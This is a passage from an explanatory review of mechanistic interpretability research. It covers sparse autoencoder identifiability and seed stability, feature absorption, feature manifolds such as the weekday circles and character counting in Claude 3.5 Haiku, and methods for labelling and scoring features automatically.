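Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, give general conditions for recovering the original dictionary. A code is k-sparse if at most k of its strengths are nonzero. Suppose that different k-sparse codes always produce different activations, and that the sample contains enough varied combinations of features. Then any dictionary of the same size that reproduces the whole sample with k-sparse codes must be the original one, up to the order and scale of its directions.

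*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states the first condition as a requirement that the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, be greater than 2k. In the small example, any two directions are independent but all three are dependent, so the spark is 3. That is enough for k = 1, where one sample from each ray determines the dictionary. For k = 2 the spark would have to exceed 4, and because it doesn't, one activation can have two readings.

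Neither condition is easy to check for a real SAE. Computing the spark is NP-hard, and no practical method is known for thousands of directions. One of Hillar and Sommer's results requires k + 1 random samples of every possible set of k features. For a dictionary of 16,384 features with 64 active at a time, that is about 10¹⁸² samples, while Gerasimov and colleagues trained such SAEs on a billion. The true requirement may be far smaller, since Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) later proved in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that far fewer combinations can be enough. They also proved that some directions are recoverable even from noisy data or when the spark condition fails.

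Several newer results apply directly to SAEs. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that features can be identifiable even when their number is unknown and exceeds the number of dimensions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reaches a discouraging conclusion about SAEs in general, but proves that they recover the true features in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost no activation contains more than one feature. The proof also requires that no two directions have a positive inner product. The three rays meet both requirements.

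Real activations are harder. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that even a perfectly repeatable dictionary isn't always enough, because two encoders can use the same directions, reconstruct equally well and still activate different features for the same input. They also prove that both the directions and the codes are nearly unique under four conditions:

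- The reconstruction error is small.
- Features that occur together have nearly perpendicular directions. More precisely, ‖Dz‖² stays within a small fraction of ‖z‖² for the combinations of features found in the data.
- The combinations are varied enough. For every feature, there must be pairs of inputs that have that feature in common and no other.
- The strengths vary freely within each combination.

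In the small example, d₁ + d₂ has ‖z‖² = 2 but ‖Dz‖² = 1, so it is far from meeting the second condition. Ordinary concepts can violate the third condition. If every text about lions is also about animals, then no two inputs share the "lion" feature without also sharing the "animal" feature.

Nelson and colleagues measured how repeatable the codes are. They trained SAEs from different seeds on activations from Pythia-160M, matched the features, and divided the number of features active in both codes by the number active in either. A standard TopK SAE scored 0.40. Allowing negative strengths raised this to 0.63, since the dictionary no longer needs separate features for a direction and its opposite. Their most elaborate version refines its code over five steps. It gave almost identical codes across seeds on artificial data from a known sparse dictionary, but scored only 0.38 on Pythia, even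 though it had the lowest reconstruction error.

They attribute this gap to the training procedure. It could also arise because real activations are not sparse sums of fixed directions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) studies which dictionaries are optimal for data that break these assumptions. For example, some concepts seem to need a curve rather than one direction.

### Different seeds, different features

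Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both received the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. An algorithm then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings matched it to the same feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46 degrees).

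By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For an SAE with 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Training SAEs with more seeds reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Some unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well.

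An earlier paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), found training to be robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose attribute such differences from their results to smaller dictionaries and the older ReLU design. In their tests, overlap between seeds fell as the dictionary grew and as more features were active at once, and rose with longer training.

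Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of the language model GPT-2, and counted how often each feature of one SAE had a match in the others. They compared only the decoder directions, so their criterion is looser than Paulo and Belrose's. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The table compares designs with a similar number of active features. Stable features are those that reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and unstable features are those that reappeared in at most 5%.

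| Design | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The designs that reconstruct activations best are the least repeatable. Longer training did not solve this problem, since about 8% of TopK features were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

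However, removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones. This was true even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features, to compensate for their being active less often. Automatically written descriptions of unstable features mention a "substring" 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones, so many unstable features seem to respond to fragments of words.

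Unstable features rarely reappear individually, but together they span much the same region of activation space in every run. This is the rotation problem from the discs example, confined to part of the space. The SAE finds the right plane each time, but the axes within it differ between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of the 100 true directions lay in a single plane. They note that this does not prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

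They also pooled features from several runs, kept those most likely to reappear, and briefly trained new SAEs starting from those features. The new SAEs were more stable and explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones, so anyone able to train several SAEs can avoid the trade-off in the table.

Two features with almost the same direction may still behave differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether removing a feature has the same effect on the network's output as removing its match from another seed. In the image model DINOv2, the share of matched pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11. The paper recommends reporting this share alongside the similarity of the directions.

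### Splitting and absorption

The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. When it grows, one general feature may split into several specific ones, an effect called feature splitting. Leask (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one to test whether larger dictionaries only add missing concepts. Some features improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so they carried information that it had lacked. Others could only replace features that behaved similarly. This suggests that researchers can't complete the list of concepts simply by making the dictionary bigger.

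The first group shows that the smaller dictionary was incomplete. To test whether the larger dictionary's features were indivisible, Leask trained a second SAE on that dictionary's decoder directions. Many of those directions were combinations of features that a smaller SAE had found. Leask recommends choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

Absorption is a subtler problem, which arises when one feature implies another. Suppose one feature stands for "starts with the letter L" and another for the word "lion". A user would expect both to be active on "lion", but the penalty on strengths favours a different solution. Let p and q be perpendicular directions of length one for the general and the specific feature. The activation for "lion" is p + q, and the SAE can represent it in two ways:

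- **Without absorption**, both features are active with strength 1, and the L1 penalty applies to a total of 2.
- **With absorption**, the "lion" feature changes its direction to (p + q)/√2 and is active alone with strength √2, or about 1.41.

Both solutions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty and uses one feature instead of two, which frees a place in a TopK code. The encoder can easily produce the second solution if the general feature measures p − q instead of p. The feature then gives 0 for "lion" but still responds with strength 1 to other words that start with L.

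*A is for Absorption* (2024) proves more generally that, for such hierarchical pairs, the sparsity penalty falls steadily as absorption increases while the reconstruction stays perfect. Training therefore favors a general feature with hidden exceptions. Someone who reads only the texts on which that feature is active would see only words starting with L and have no reason to suspect that "lion" is missing.

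Absorption probably isn't the main reason features differ between seeds. Paulo and Belrose note that longer training increases absorption but also makes SAEs from different seeds more alike.

### Matching pursuit

Several successors modify the SAE to better fit the structure of concepts. For instance, *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* puts the features in a fixed order and trains prefixes of increasing length to reconstruct the activation, which leaves less freedom for the features to be reordered between runs.

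*From Flat to Hierarchical* changes the encoder instead. A standard SAE measures all its features in one step, so features with overlapping directions interfere, as d₁ and d₂ did. The new design, called MP-SAE, uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing:

1. Start with the whole activation as the remainder.
2. Find the direction with the largest inner product with the remainder.
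3. Add that much of the direction to the reconstruction and subtract it from the remainder.
4. Repeat for a chosen number of steps.

The simple SAE reconstructed the activation d₁ + d₂ at half its proper length, with an error of 0.5. On the same activation, matching pursuit first takes 0.5 of d₁, leaving a remainder of length 0.87. It then takes 0.75 of d₂, which leaves 0.43, and another 0.375 of d₁, which leaves 0.22. The strengths of d₁ and d₂ are now 0.875 and 0.75, and further steps bring both closer to 1.

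After each step, the remainder is perpendicular to the direction just chosen. This suits hierarchies in which a general concept and its subtypes have perpendicular directions, while the subtypes overlap with one another. The encoder can remove "animal" first, then look for the kind of animal in what is left. Because later choices depend on earlier ones, the method can detect features that no single weighted sum of the activation would reveal. On an artificial hierarchy, it was the only design tested that preserved relations both within and between levels. Users can change the number of steps after training, and an extra step never makes the reconstruction worse.

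Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee more repeatable features, though. Nelson and colleagues' five-step encoder refines its code in stages, as matching pursuit does, but by a different method. On real activations, its codes agreed less across seeds than those of a standard SAE.

### Grouping by meaning and mechanism

A list of features doesn't show which of them work together to produce an answer. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, therefore look for groups of answers instead of single directions. They give a language model one prompt, such as a question about who sang a particular song, and sample 500 different continuations. They describe each continuation in two ways:

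- **Its meaning** is a vector from a separate model that places texts with similar meanings close together.
- **Its mechanism** is a list of how much each internal feature, computed while the model reads the prompt, contributed to the continuation. The features come from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but use sparse features to predict a layer's output from its input. The contribution of a feature is its strength multiplied by the derivative of the output score with respect to that strength, averaged over the tokens of the continuation.

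The two descriptions can disagree. Two continuations may mean the same thing but depend on different features, or depend on similar features and mean different things. The method groups the continuations by minimising

H + β_e D_e + β_a D_a

where H grows with the number of groups and the evenness of their sizes, and D_e and D_a measure how much the members of a group differ in meaning and in mechanism. The user sets the two weights. Larger weights produce more and finer groups, and the ratio between them decides whether meaning or mechanism counts for more. Nobody has to specify the number of groups or a target answer in advance.

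Cho and colleagues tested this on 300 ambiguous questions with the language model Qwen3-8B. They compared it with ordinary clustering by meaning alone and by mechanism alone, with about the same number of groups. Their method had the lowest combined difference within groups in 94% of settings. This is weak evidence that the groups are meaningful, because the method minimises almost the same quantity that the test measures. The comparison does show that neither description can replace the other, since clustering by either one left large differences in the other.

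## What if the meaningful unit is a curve or a surface?

A sparse autoencoder gives each feature a fixed direction and a strength. That suits a concept that can be present in a text to varying degrees, such as baseball, but not the days of the week. If a network stored the day along one direction, from Monday at 1 to Sunday at 7, Sunday and Monday would be further apart than any other pair, although they are neighbours, and four days after Friday would be 9, which doesn't correspond to a day. Seven perpendicular directions, one for each day, would avoid this, but every pair of days would then be equally far apart, so the arrangement wouldn't reflect their order.

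A circle solves both problems. If the days are equally spaced around it, neighbours are always about 51 degrees apart, and counting forward n days means rotating by n times that angle, even past Sunday. As with the angle of the mug, no single direction is enough to identify the day, since Tuesday and Sunday are equally far along the direction that points to Monday. Researchers call a curve or surface a feature manifold when one concept varies along it.

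### Circles among the features of a sparse autoencoder

Two directions don't always form one unit, since they may just hold two separate concepts. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, therefore define when a feature with several dimensions is reducible. It is reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

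- The parts are independent, so p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). The latitude and longitude of places in a text might be an example.
- The parts are never active together, as when each breed of dog has its own direction.

A circle meets neither condition. When the first coordinate is at its maximum, the second must be zero, so the two are not independent, and rotating the axes doesn't change this. Most points on the circle also have two nonzero coordinates.

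The search for such features starts from an ordinary SAE. The sparsity penalty discourages the SAE from reproducing a circle with only two directions, because both would have to be active for almost every point. The SAE therefore tends to learn many directions that point to different parts of the circle, and neighbouring ones are similar. Engels and colleagues group dictionary directions by similarity, reconstruct the activations from one group at a time, and inspect the resulting points by eye or with numerical tests for reducibility. They found circles for days and months in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that those models use such circles to answer questions like "what is four months after January?"

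This counts as discovery without labels, because the grouping used no day names. People then recognised the circles from the words that had produced the points. But inspection by eye favours shapes that people already expect.

A circular arrangement also has more than one possible cause. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes true feature manifolds from arrangements of separate features that often occur together. For example, twelve separate month features could form a ring because some months tend to appear in the same texts, even if no single feature takes the month as its value.

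### A theory of distance

If a concept does lie on a curve, do distances along the curve mean anything? Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give conditions under which they do. They define a feature as a metric space, which is a set of values Z together with a distance d between them. For years, Z could run from 1900 to 1999, with d the number of years between two dates. For colours, Z could be the colour wheel, with distance measured around it. An activation is then a sum over the features present in the input,

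Ψ(x) = Σ ρ(x) v(x)

where ρ is the strength of each feature and v is a vector of length one that can change with the feature's value. In the standard account of superposition, v is fixed.

The theory makes two assumptions about each feature. The first is that a continuous, one-to-one map φ takes each value z to its vector φ(z). If Z is also closed and bounded, the curve or surface traced by φ has the same topology as the concept, so a circular concept must form a loop. The second assumption is that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of the two vectors depends only on the distance between the values:

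cos(φ(z), φ(z′)) = g(d²)

Here g is a smooth function that falls as d grows from zero. Nothing else about g needs to be known. Since the vectors have length one, the squared distance between them is

2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0) d²

so a short step of size d in the concept moves the vector by √(−2g′(0)) × d. Adding up short steps shows that every path on the manifold is longer than the matching path in the concept by the same constant factor. Geodesic distance along the manifold then equals distance within the concept, apart from the choice of unit.

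Modell and colleagues also suggest why the curves bend through so many dimensions. The next layer mainly takes weighted sums of an activation. A weighted sum could recover z and little else from a simple arc, but if the curve also bends in proportion to z² and z³, it can recover those functions too.

Modell and colleagues tested the theory on colours and dates in a commercial text-embedding model from OpenAI, and on the years that Engels and colleagues had found in GPT-2. The years lay along the curve in almost perfect order, but recent years were further apart. Modell and colleagues then replaced the year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released, and distances along the curve matched this scale with a correlation of 0.99. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is about 4.6 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910. Dates matched a yearly circle with a correlation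 of 0.97, while the evidence for colours was weak.

These tests all started with a known variable and a guess about the distances between its values. In the test on years, the researchers revised that guess after seeing the result. Modell and colleagues acknowledge that even a starting guess is hard to find for a concept such as emotion. Without labels, as with the head-direction ring, a researcher could not tell from the curve whether equal lengths along it represented equal numbers of years.

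### Counting characters to the end of a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a language model using such a curve. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, breaks lines in fixed-width text. The task is awkward because the model receives tokens, not letters. It has to work out how many characters the current line contains, compare that with the length of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits.

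Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve, somewhat like a helix. Six dimensions capture 95% of its variation. A linear probe could predict the count from an early layer with an R² of 0.985, even though the count doesn't lie along a single straight direction. The curve is a compromise between a straight line, which would have to be very long to keep 150 counts distinguishable, and 150 perpendicular directions, which would use far too much of the space.

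The comparison with the line width happens in attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens. A head multiplies the current token's vector and each earlier token's vector by learned matrices, and attends to the earlier tokens for which the inner product of the results is large. Here the current token carries the count i, and the last line break carries the line width k. In a simplified version with both on a circle, at a degrees per character, the head rotates the count forward by δ characters. The inner product is then proportional to

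cos(a(i + δ − k))

which is largest when exactly δ characters remain. If both numbers lay on a straight line, the inner product would be proportional to i × k, which has no peak near the end of the line.

In the real model, the vectors for counts and widths start with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After one head's matrices transform them, the similarity is close to 1 when the count is slightly below the width. One such head's output doesn't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets together cover the whole range. Later in the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. Such a boundary predicted line breaks with a score of 0.91, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

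Interventions support this account. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average activation for one count with that for another, only in the six dimensions containing the curve, they changed whether the model predicted a line break. They also found that some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes. Inserting it into ordinary prose drew the heads' attention away from the last line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 other two-character strings they tried had only moderate effects.

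This discovery was made partly without labels. The researchers first tried probes but made little progress, because they didn't yet know that the model represents line width and character count separately. They then turned to features that a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers, had learned without labels. These features led them to the right variable, but dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and reading examples did not make the differences clear. The features' roles became clear only when the researchers tested them on texts with known character counts. Finding the curve also required these labels, because it comes from averaging activations by count.

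### A sphere of stars

Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, look for a surface instead of a curve. They inserted the names of 188 stars, constellations and other objects into 25 prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is". No prompt contained coordinates. For seven open models, they reduced the activations to eight principal components and used linear regression to predict each object's position on the celestial sphere, leaving that object out of the fit.

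For six of the models, the best layers explained 65% to 85% of the variation in position, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees. Random guesses would have a median error of 90 degrees, and a typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees. A flat star chart would also preserve many of the distances, so Berdnikov and Liokumovich looked in the activations for the break that such a chart needs at its edge, and found no sign of it.

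The researchers began with the true positions, so this is a supervised result, though the sphere was prominent enough to appear among the leading components before they used those positions. The result also depended on the prompts. With more general ones, such as "the age of X is estimated to be", almost nothing of the sphere remained in the top eight components. It's unclear what the sphere is for, because the models can give far more accurate coordinates when asked directly. The exception among the seven, gpt-oss-120b, placed over 70% of the objects within one degree when asked. No interventions tested whether any model uses the sphere.

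### How sparse autoencoders break up a curve

Gurnee and colleagues found ten features for the character count, each active over a limited range. For example, one responded to roughly 35–55 characters and another to roughly 45–65. These features follow the curve quite well, but each one looks like a separate concept.

A circle shows why an SAE does this. If only one feature can be active at a time, and n directions point to evenly spaced places on a circle of radius 1, the largest reconstruction error is sin(180°/n). That is 0.38 with 8 directions, 0.20 with 16 and 0.10 with 32, so halving the error takes about twice as many directions. If two features could be active at once, three directions would reproduce the circle exactly. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves more generally that when fewer features can be active than the concept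 has dimensions, the number of directions must grow without limit as the permitted error shrinks.

In April 2026, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined which of these solutions real SAEs find. They distinguish three outcomes:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of features reproduces the whole manifold.
- **Shattering:** different features cover separate regions, and few are active together.
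- **Dilution:** many overlapping, partly redundant features share the work.

On artificial data with known shapes, capture was best when an intermediate number of features could be active. On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues trained five SAE designs and counted how many features it took to reconstruct manifolds for concepts such as colour, temperature and age. The reconstructions kept improving as features were added well beyond the number of dimensions each manifold occupies, so the SAEs were in the dilution regime. For calendar years, most SAEs had some features for the last digit, active once every ten years, and others for the decade. The features' combined output still contains the curve, but nobody would see it by reading them one by one.

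This may also explain some of the disagreement between SAEs, since the same curve can be divided in many ways. Bhalla and colleagues found that the directions differed a lot from one SAE to another, but that each SAE's directions together gave very similar coordinates to points on a particular manifold.

### Putting the pieces together

To recover a manifold without labels, one has to work out which features belong to it. Bhalla and colleagues argue that similar directions are a poor guide, because features covering distant parts of a curve may point in quite different directions. They use the pattern of activity instead. Let sᵢ be 1 when feature i is active and −1 when it is not. They fit an Ising model, which physicists devised for magnets:

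p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between features i and j after accounting for the other features. Two features with a positive J tend to be active together, while two with a strongly negative J are rarely active together, as features for different parts of a shattered curve would be. Either is evidence that the two features belong to the same manifold.

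They compared this with other measures on the top three features for each of colours, days and temperature, which they had selected with labels. The Ising links and a simpler measure of joint activity separated the three groups most clearly, while similarity of direction failed. The test was small, though, and Engels and colleagues did find the weekday circle by similarity of direction. Applied to a whole SAE, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group the researchers had not looked for, which follows the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. This is the clearest case here of finding a shape before knowing what it represents. Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless call such recovery unreliable, because many features respond to more than one thing.

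With labels, the search can skip the SAE. An ordinary probe predicts a fixed target, such as a year z. The method in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* also learns which functions of the year are easy to predict. It looks for a function f and weights w that minimise the average of

(f(z) − w · x − b)²

plus penalties for complexity, where x is the activation. It then repeats this for further functions that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A second regression finds the direction u that goes with each function, and the manifold is the sum of the terms u f(z). With the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books, the method found a curve in Llama 2 7B on which a linear readout can roughly separate the decades. Steering along it changed the release years that the model gave. The paper describes the method as supervised, so it can show how a model represents time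 but can't reveal that time is a concept worth looking for.

### A ring or seven clusters?

All of these methods join a limited number of points into a smooth shape, and the points in between may mean nothing. The weekday circle is a good case for checking this because it has only seven labelled positions.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) offer evidence that the curve matters. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the activations at layer 28 for each correct answer, and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They then moved the activation from one day to another in 50 steps. The model's answer shifted smoothly through the days in between when they followed the curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours when they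 followed a straight line across the middle of the loop. On average across weekdays, months, letters and ages, the straight path also produced outputs 2.8 times as far from the model's normal ones as the curved path did. When the researchers instead searched for activations that would make the answer change smoothly, they recovered a path close to the curve. Bhalla and colleagues saw smooth changes at layer 19 when they moved between averages for neighbouring values.

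Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim argued in *Spokes, Not a Ring* (October 2026) that the weekdays are seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. They ran four tests, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B.

They also steered early, at layer 2, moving the activation around the ring at a constant speed and leaving many more layers to process the change. The output then changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly between days. A small movement along the ring had 3.7 times as much effect between days as at a day. This ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B but only 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. Averaged over all directions of movement, the ratios fell to 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01, respectively. The same steps appeared when they used Wurgaft and colleagues' questions.

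**Time of day.** Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "early morning" shift a day's position towards the previous day, as if the ring represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally long step in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours.

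A point between Monday and Wednesday might represent uncertainty about which of the two days is meant. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Wednesday, her flight leaves", the activations stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the ring, not round it, as the uncertainty grew. For neighbouring days, the two groups of activations were too close together to separate clearly.

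Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 short excerpts of ordinary web text that end in a day name. At first, the activations for each day were widely scattered. The researchers then replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average activation across the seven versions, which removes any shift that the context causes for all days alike. After this subtraction, the activations formed seven distinct clusters.

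The results conflict less than the two titles suggest. Late steering shows that the order of the days around the circle affects the output. It can't show that the model ever produces the points in between, because little processing is left at layer 28, so blending the activations for two days roughly blends their probabilities. Some gradual change is also guaranteed, since a network's output is a continuous function of its activations, so it matters more where the change happens. With early steering, most of it happens between the days.

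One weakness of the early-steering test is that it treats low sensitivity as a sign that a model naturally produces an activation, a link that Gupta and colleagues accept needs more study. The tests on time, uncertainty and ordinary text are more direct, though they can rule out only the meanings that somebody thought to try. Together, the tests make a strong case against a continuous weekday ring, but not against the circular order. The shortest closed route through the seven averages still visits the days in calendar order. An analyst could find that route without knowing the days' names but, as with the mug, would not know its starting point or direction.

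Weekdays are also easy to challenge in this way, because no word names a day halfway between Monday and Tuesday. Colours and temperatures have intermediate values, but Gupta and colleagues leave continuously varying concepts such as colour to future work.

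## How is a direction given a name from examples?

Single features get their names much as the weekday circle did, from the inputs that activate them. A few dozen features are manageable for one person, but a sparse autoencoder can have millions, so language models now do most of the reading. The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a large collection of inputs and record how active the feature is on each.
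2. Select some inputs, usually those with the highest activation, and mark the words on which the feature is active.
3. Show them to a person or a language model (the explainer), who writes a short description.
4. Give only the description to another model (the scorer), which predicts where the feature will be active in new inputs.

The last step is necessary because almost any 20 passages have something in common. Newer methods have a model describe a single activation in words, but the procedure above is still the usual one for features.

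### Predicting the activation at every token

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied this procedure to neurons, the individual units of a network's layers, in GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the details. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts, and GPT-4 described each neuron from the 20 texts that activated it most. GPT-4 then received only the description and predicted the neuron's activation at each token of other texts. The simulation score is the correlation between the true activations a and the predictions s:

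score = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and 0 means that they are useless.

A stricter version replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones inside the network and measures how much the output probabilities change. If D_sim is this change, and D_mean is the change from replacing every activation with the neuron's average, the score is

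1 − D_sim / D_mean

This takes much more computation. Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

According to OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147. One likely reason for the low scores is that a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Bills and colleagues therefore searched for better directions in that layer by alternately describing a direction and adjusting it to fit the simulated activations. These directions scored 0.718 on average, though the search favored directions that are easy to describe, which was bound to raise the score.

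*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the same descriptions by checking whether each neuron responded to every input that matched its description and to no others. Even the descriptions given the highest confidence had high error rates.

### Yes-or-no scores

An SAE feature is inactive on almost every token, so most of the work in predicting it lies in knowing when it is active at all. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, therefore proposed cheaper scores that ask for a yes or no. In detection, the scorer reads a passage and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some words in the passage are already marked, and the scorer judges whether the marks are in the right places. A common way to summarise the answers is balanced accuracy:

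½ × (share of active passages judged active + share of inactive passages judged inactive)

Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows Paulo and colleagues' estimates of the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each, at 2024 prices.

| Score | With Llama 70B | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
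| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Fuzzing and detection scores take less compute than simulation scores and do not seem to be worse. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted passages on which the features were active. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

The descriptions depended on which passages the explainer saw. When it saw only the passages with the strongest activations, its descriptions were short and specific but often didn't fit passages with weaker activations. Passages from the whole range of activations led to descriptions that covered more cases, though some were too broad to be informative.

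### A feature for pets with the label "dogs"

Suppose a feature responds to pets, and most strongly to dogs. The explainer receives the passages with the strongest activations, nearly all about dogs, and produces the label "dogs". The test set contains 50 passages that activate the feature, 45 about dogs and five about other pets, and 50 random passages that mention no animals. A scorer that applies the label correctly finds 45 of the 50 active passages and rejects all 50 inactive ones. The balanced accuracy is (0.90 + 1.00)/2 = 0.95, an excellent score even though the label wrongly leaves out other pets.

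Weaker activations make the error easier to see. If we sample evenly across all strengths, perhaps only 20 of the 50 active passages are about dogs and the other 30 are about cats, rabbits and hamsters. The score for "dogs" then falls to 0.70.

This change does not expose the opposite mistake, the label "animals", which fits every active passage and none of the random ones. To expose it, we need near misses, which are inactive passages that resemble the active ones. Suppose 25 of the 50 inactive passages are now about wild or farm animals, including ten about packs of wild dogs.

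| Label | Mostly strong activations, random others | All strengths, random others | All strengths, near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dogs" | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| "animals" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| "pets" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Only the last test identifies the right label. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues sample activations of different strengths but use random passages as controls. Their test can therefore penalise the label "dogs" but will seldom penalise "animals".

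A larger random sample would not solve this. If 20,000 out of a million passages mention animals, and the feature activates on 1,000 of those and no others, the label "animals" still has a balanced accuracy of 0.99, even though 19 out of 20 passages that fit it leave the feature inactive. Intersection over union divides the number of passages that both fit the label and activate the feature by the number that do either, which gives only 0.05 here.

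*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a similar pets example to motivate two general tests of scoring methods. Both tests start with the inputs that fit a unit's correct label. One removes half of them at random, which makes the label too narrow, as "dogs" is for pets. The other adds as many wrong inputs as there were correct ones, which makes the label too broad, as "animals" is. A sound scoring method should give the altered label a lower score in both tests.

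Only five of the 18 scores passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve. Balanced accuracy fell for 98.7% of units when the label was too narrow, but for only 53.7% when it was too broad. When the label was too broad, correlation, the basis of the simulation score, fell for 99.9% of units if the researchers drew inputs evenly from the data. It fell for only 60.3% if half the inputs were those that activated the unit most strongly, as is common in simulation scoring.

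### How stable are the scores?

In July 2026, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, reported results for SAE features from two language models, using about 250 features per experiment. On Pythia-160M, the average simulation score was between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on the text collection. The average detection score was between 0.66 and 0.69. (Their version of detection measures how well the scorer separates active from inactive passages, and guessing again gives 0.5.)

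The scores of individual features were much less stable than these averages. Van der Ben and colleagues repeated the procedure with a new random draw of activating passages and calculated how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. On Pythia, this share was about zero for simulation and 0.18 for detection. The ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Rewording the descriptions affected the scores far less, and the shares were then 0.86 and 0.82.

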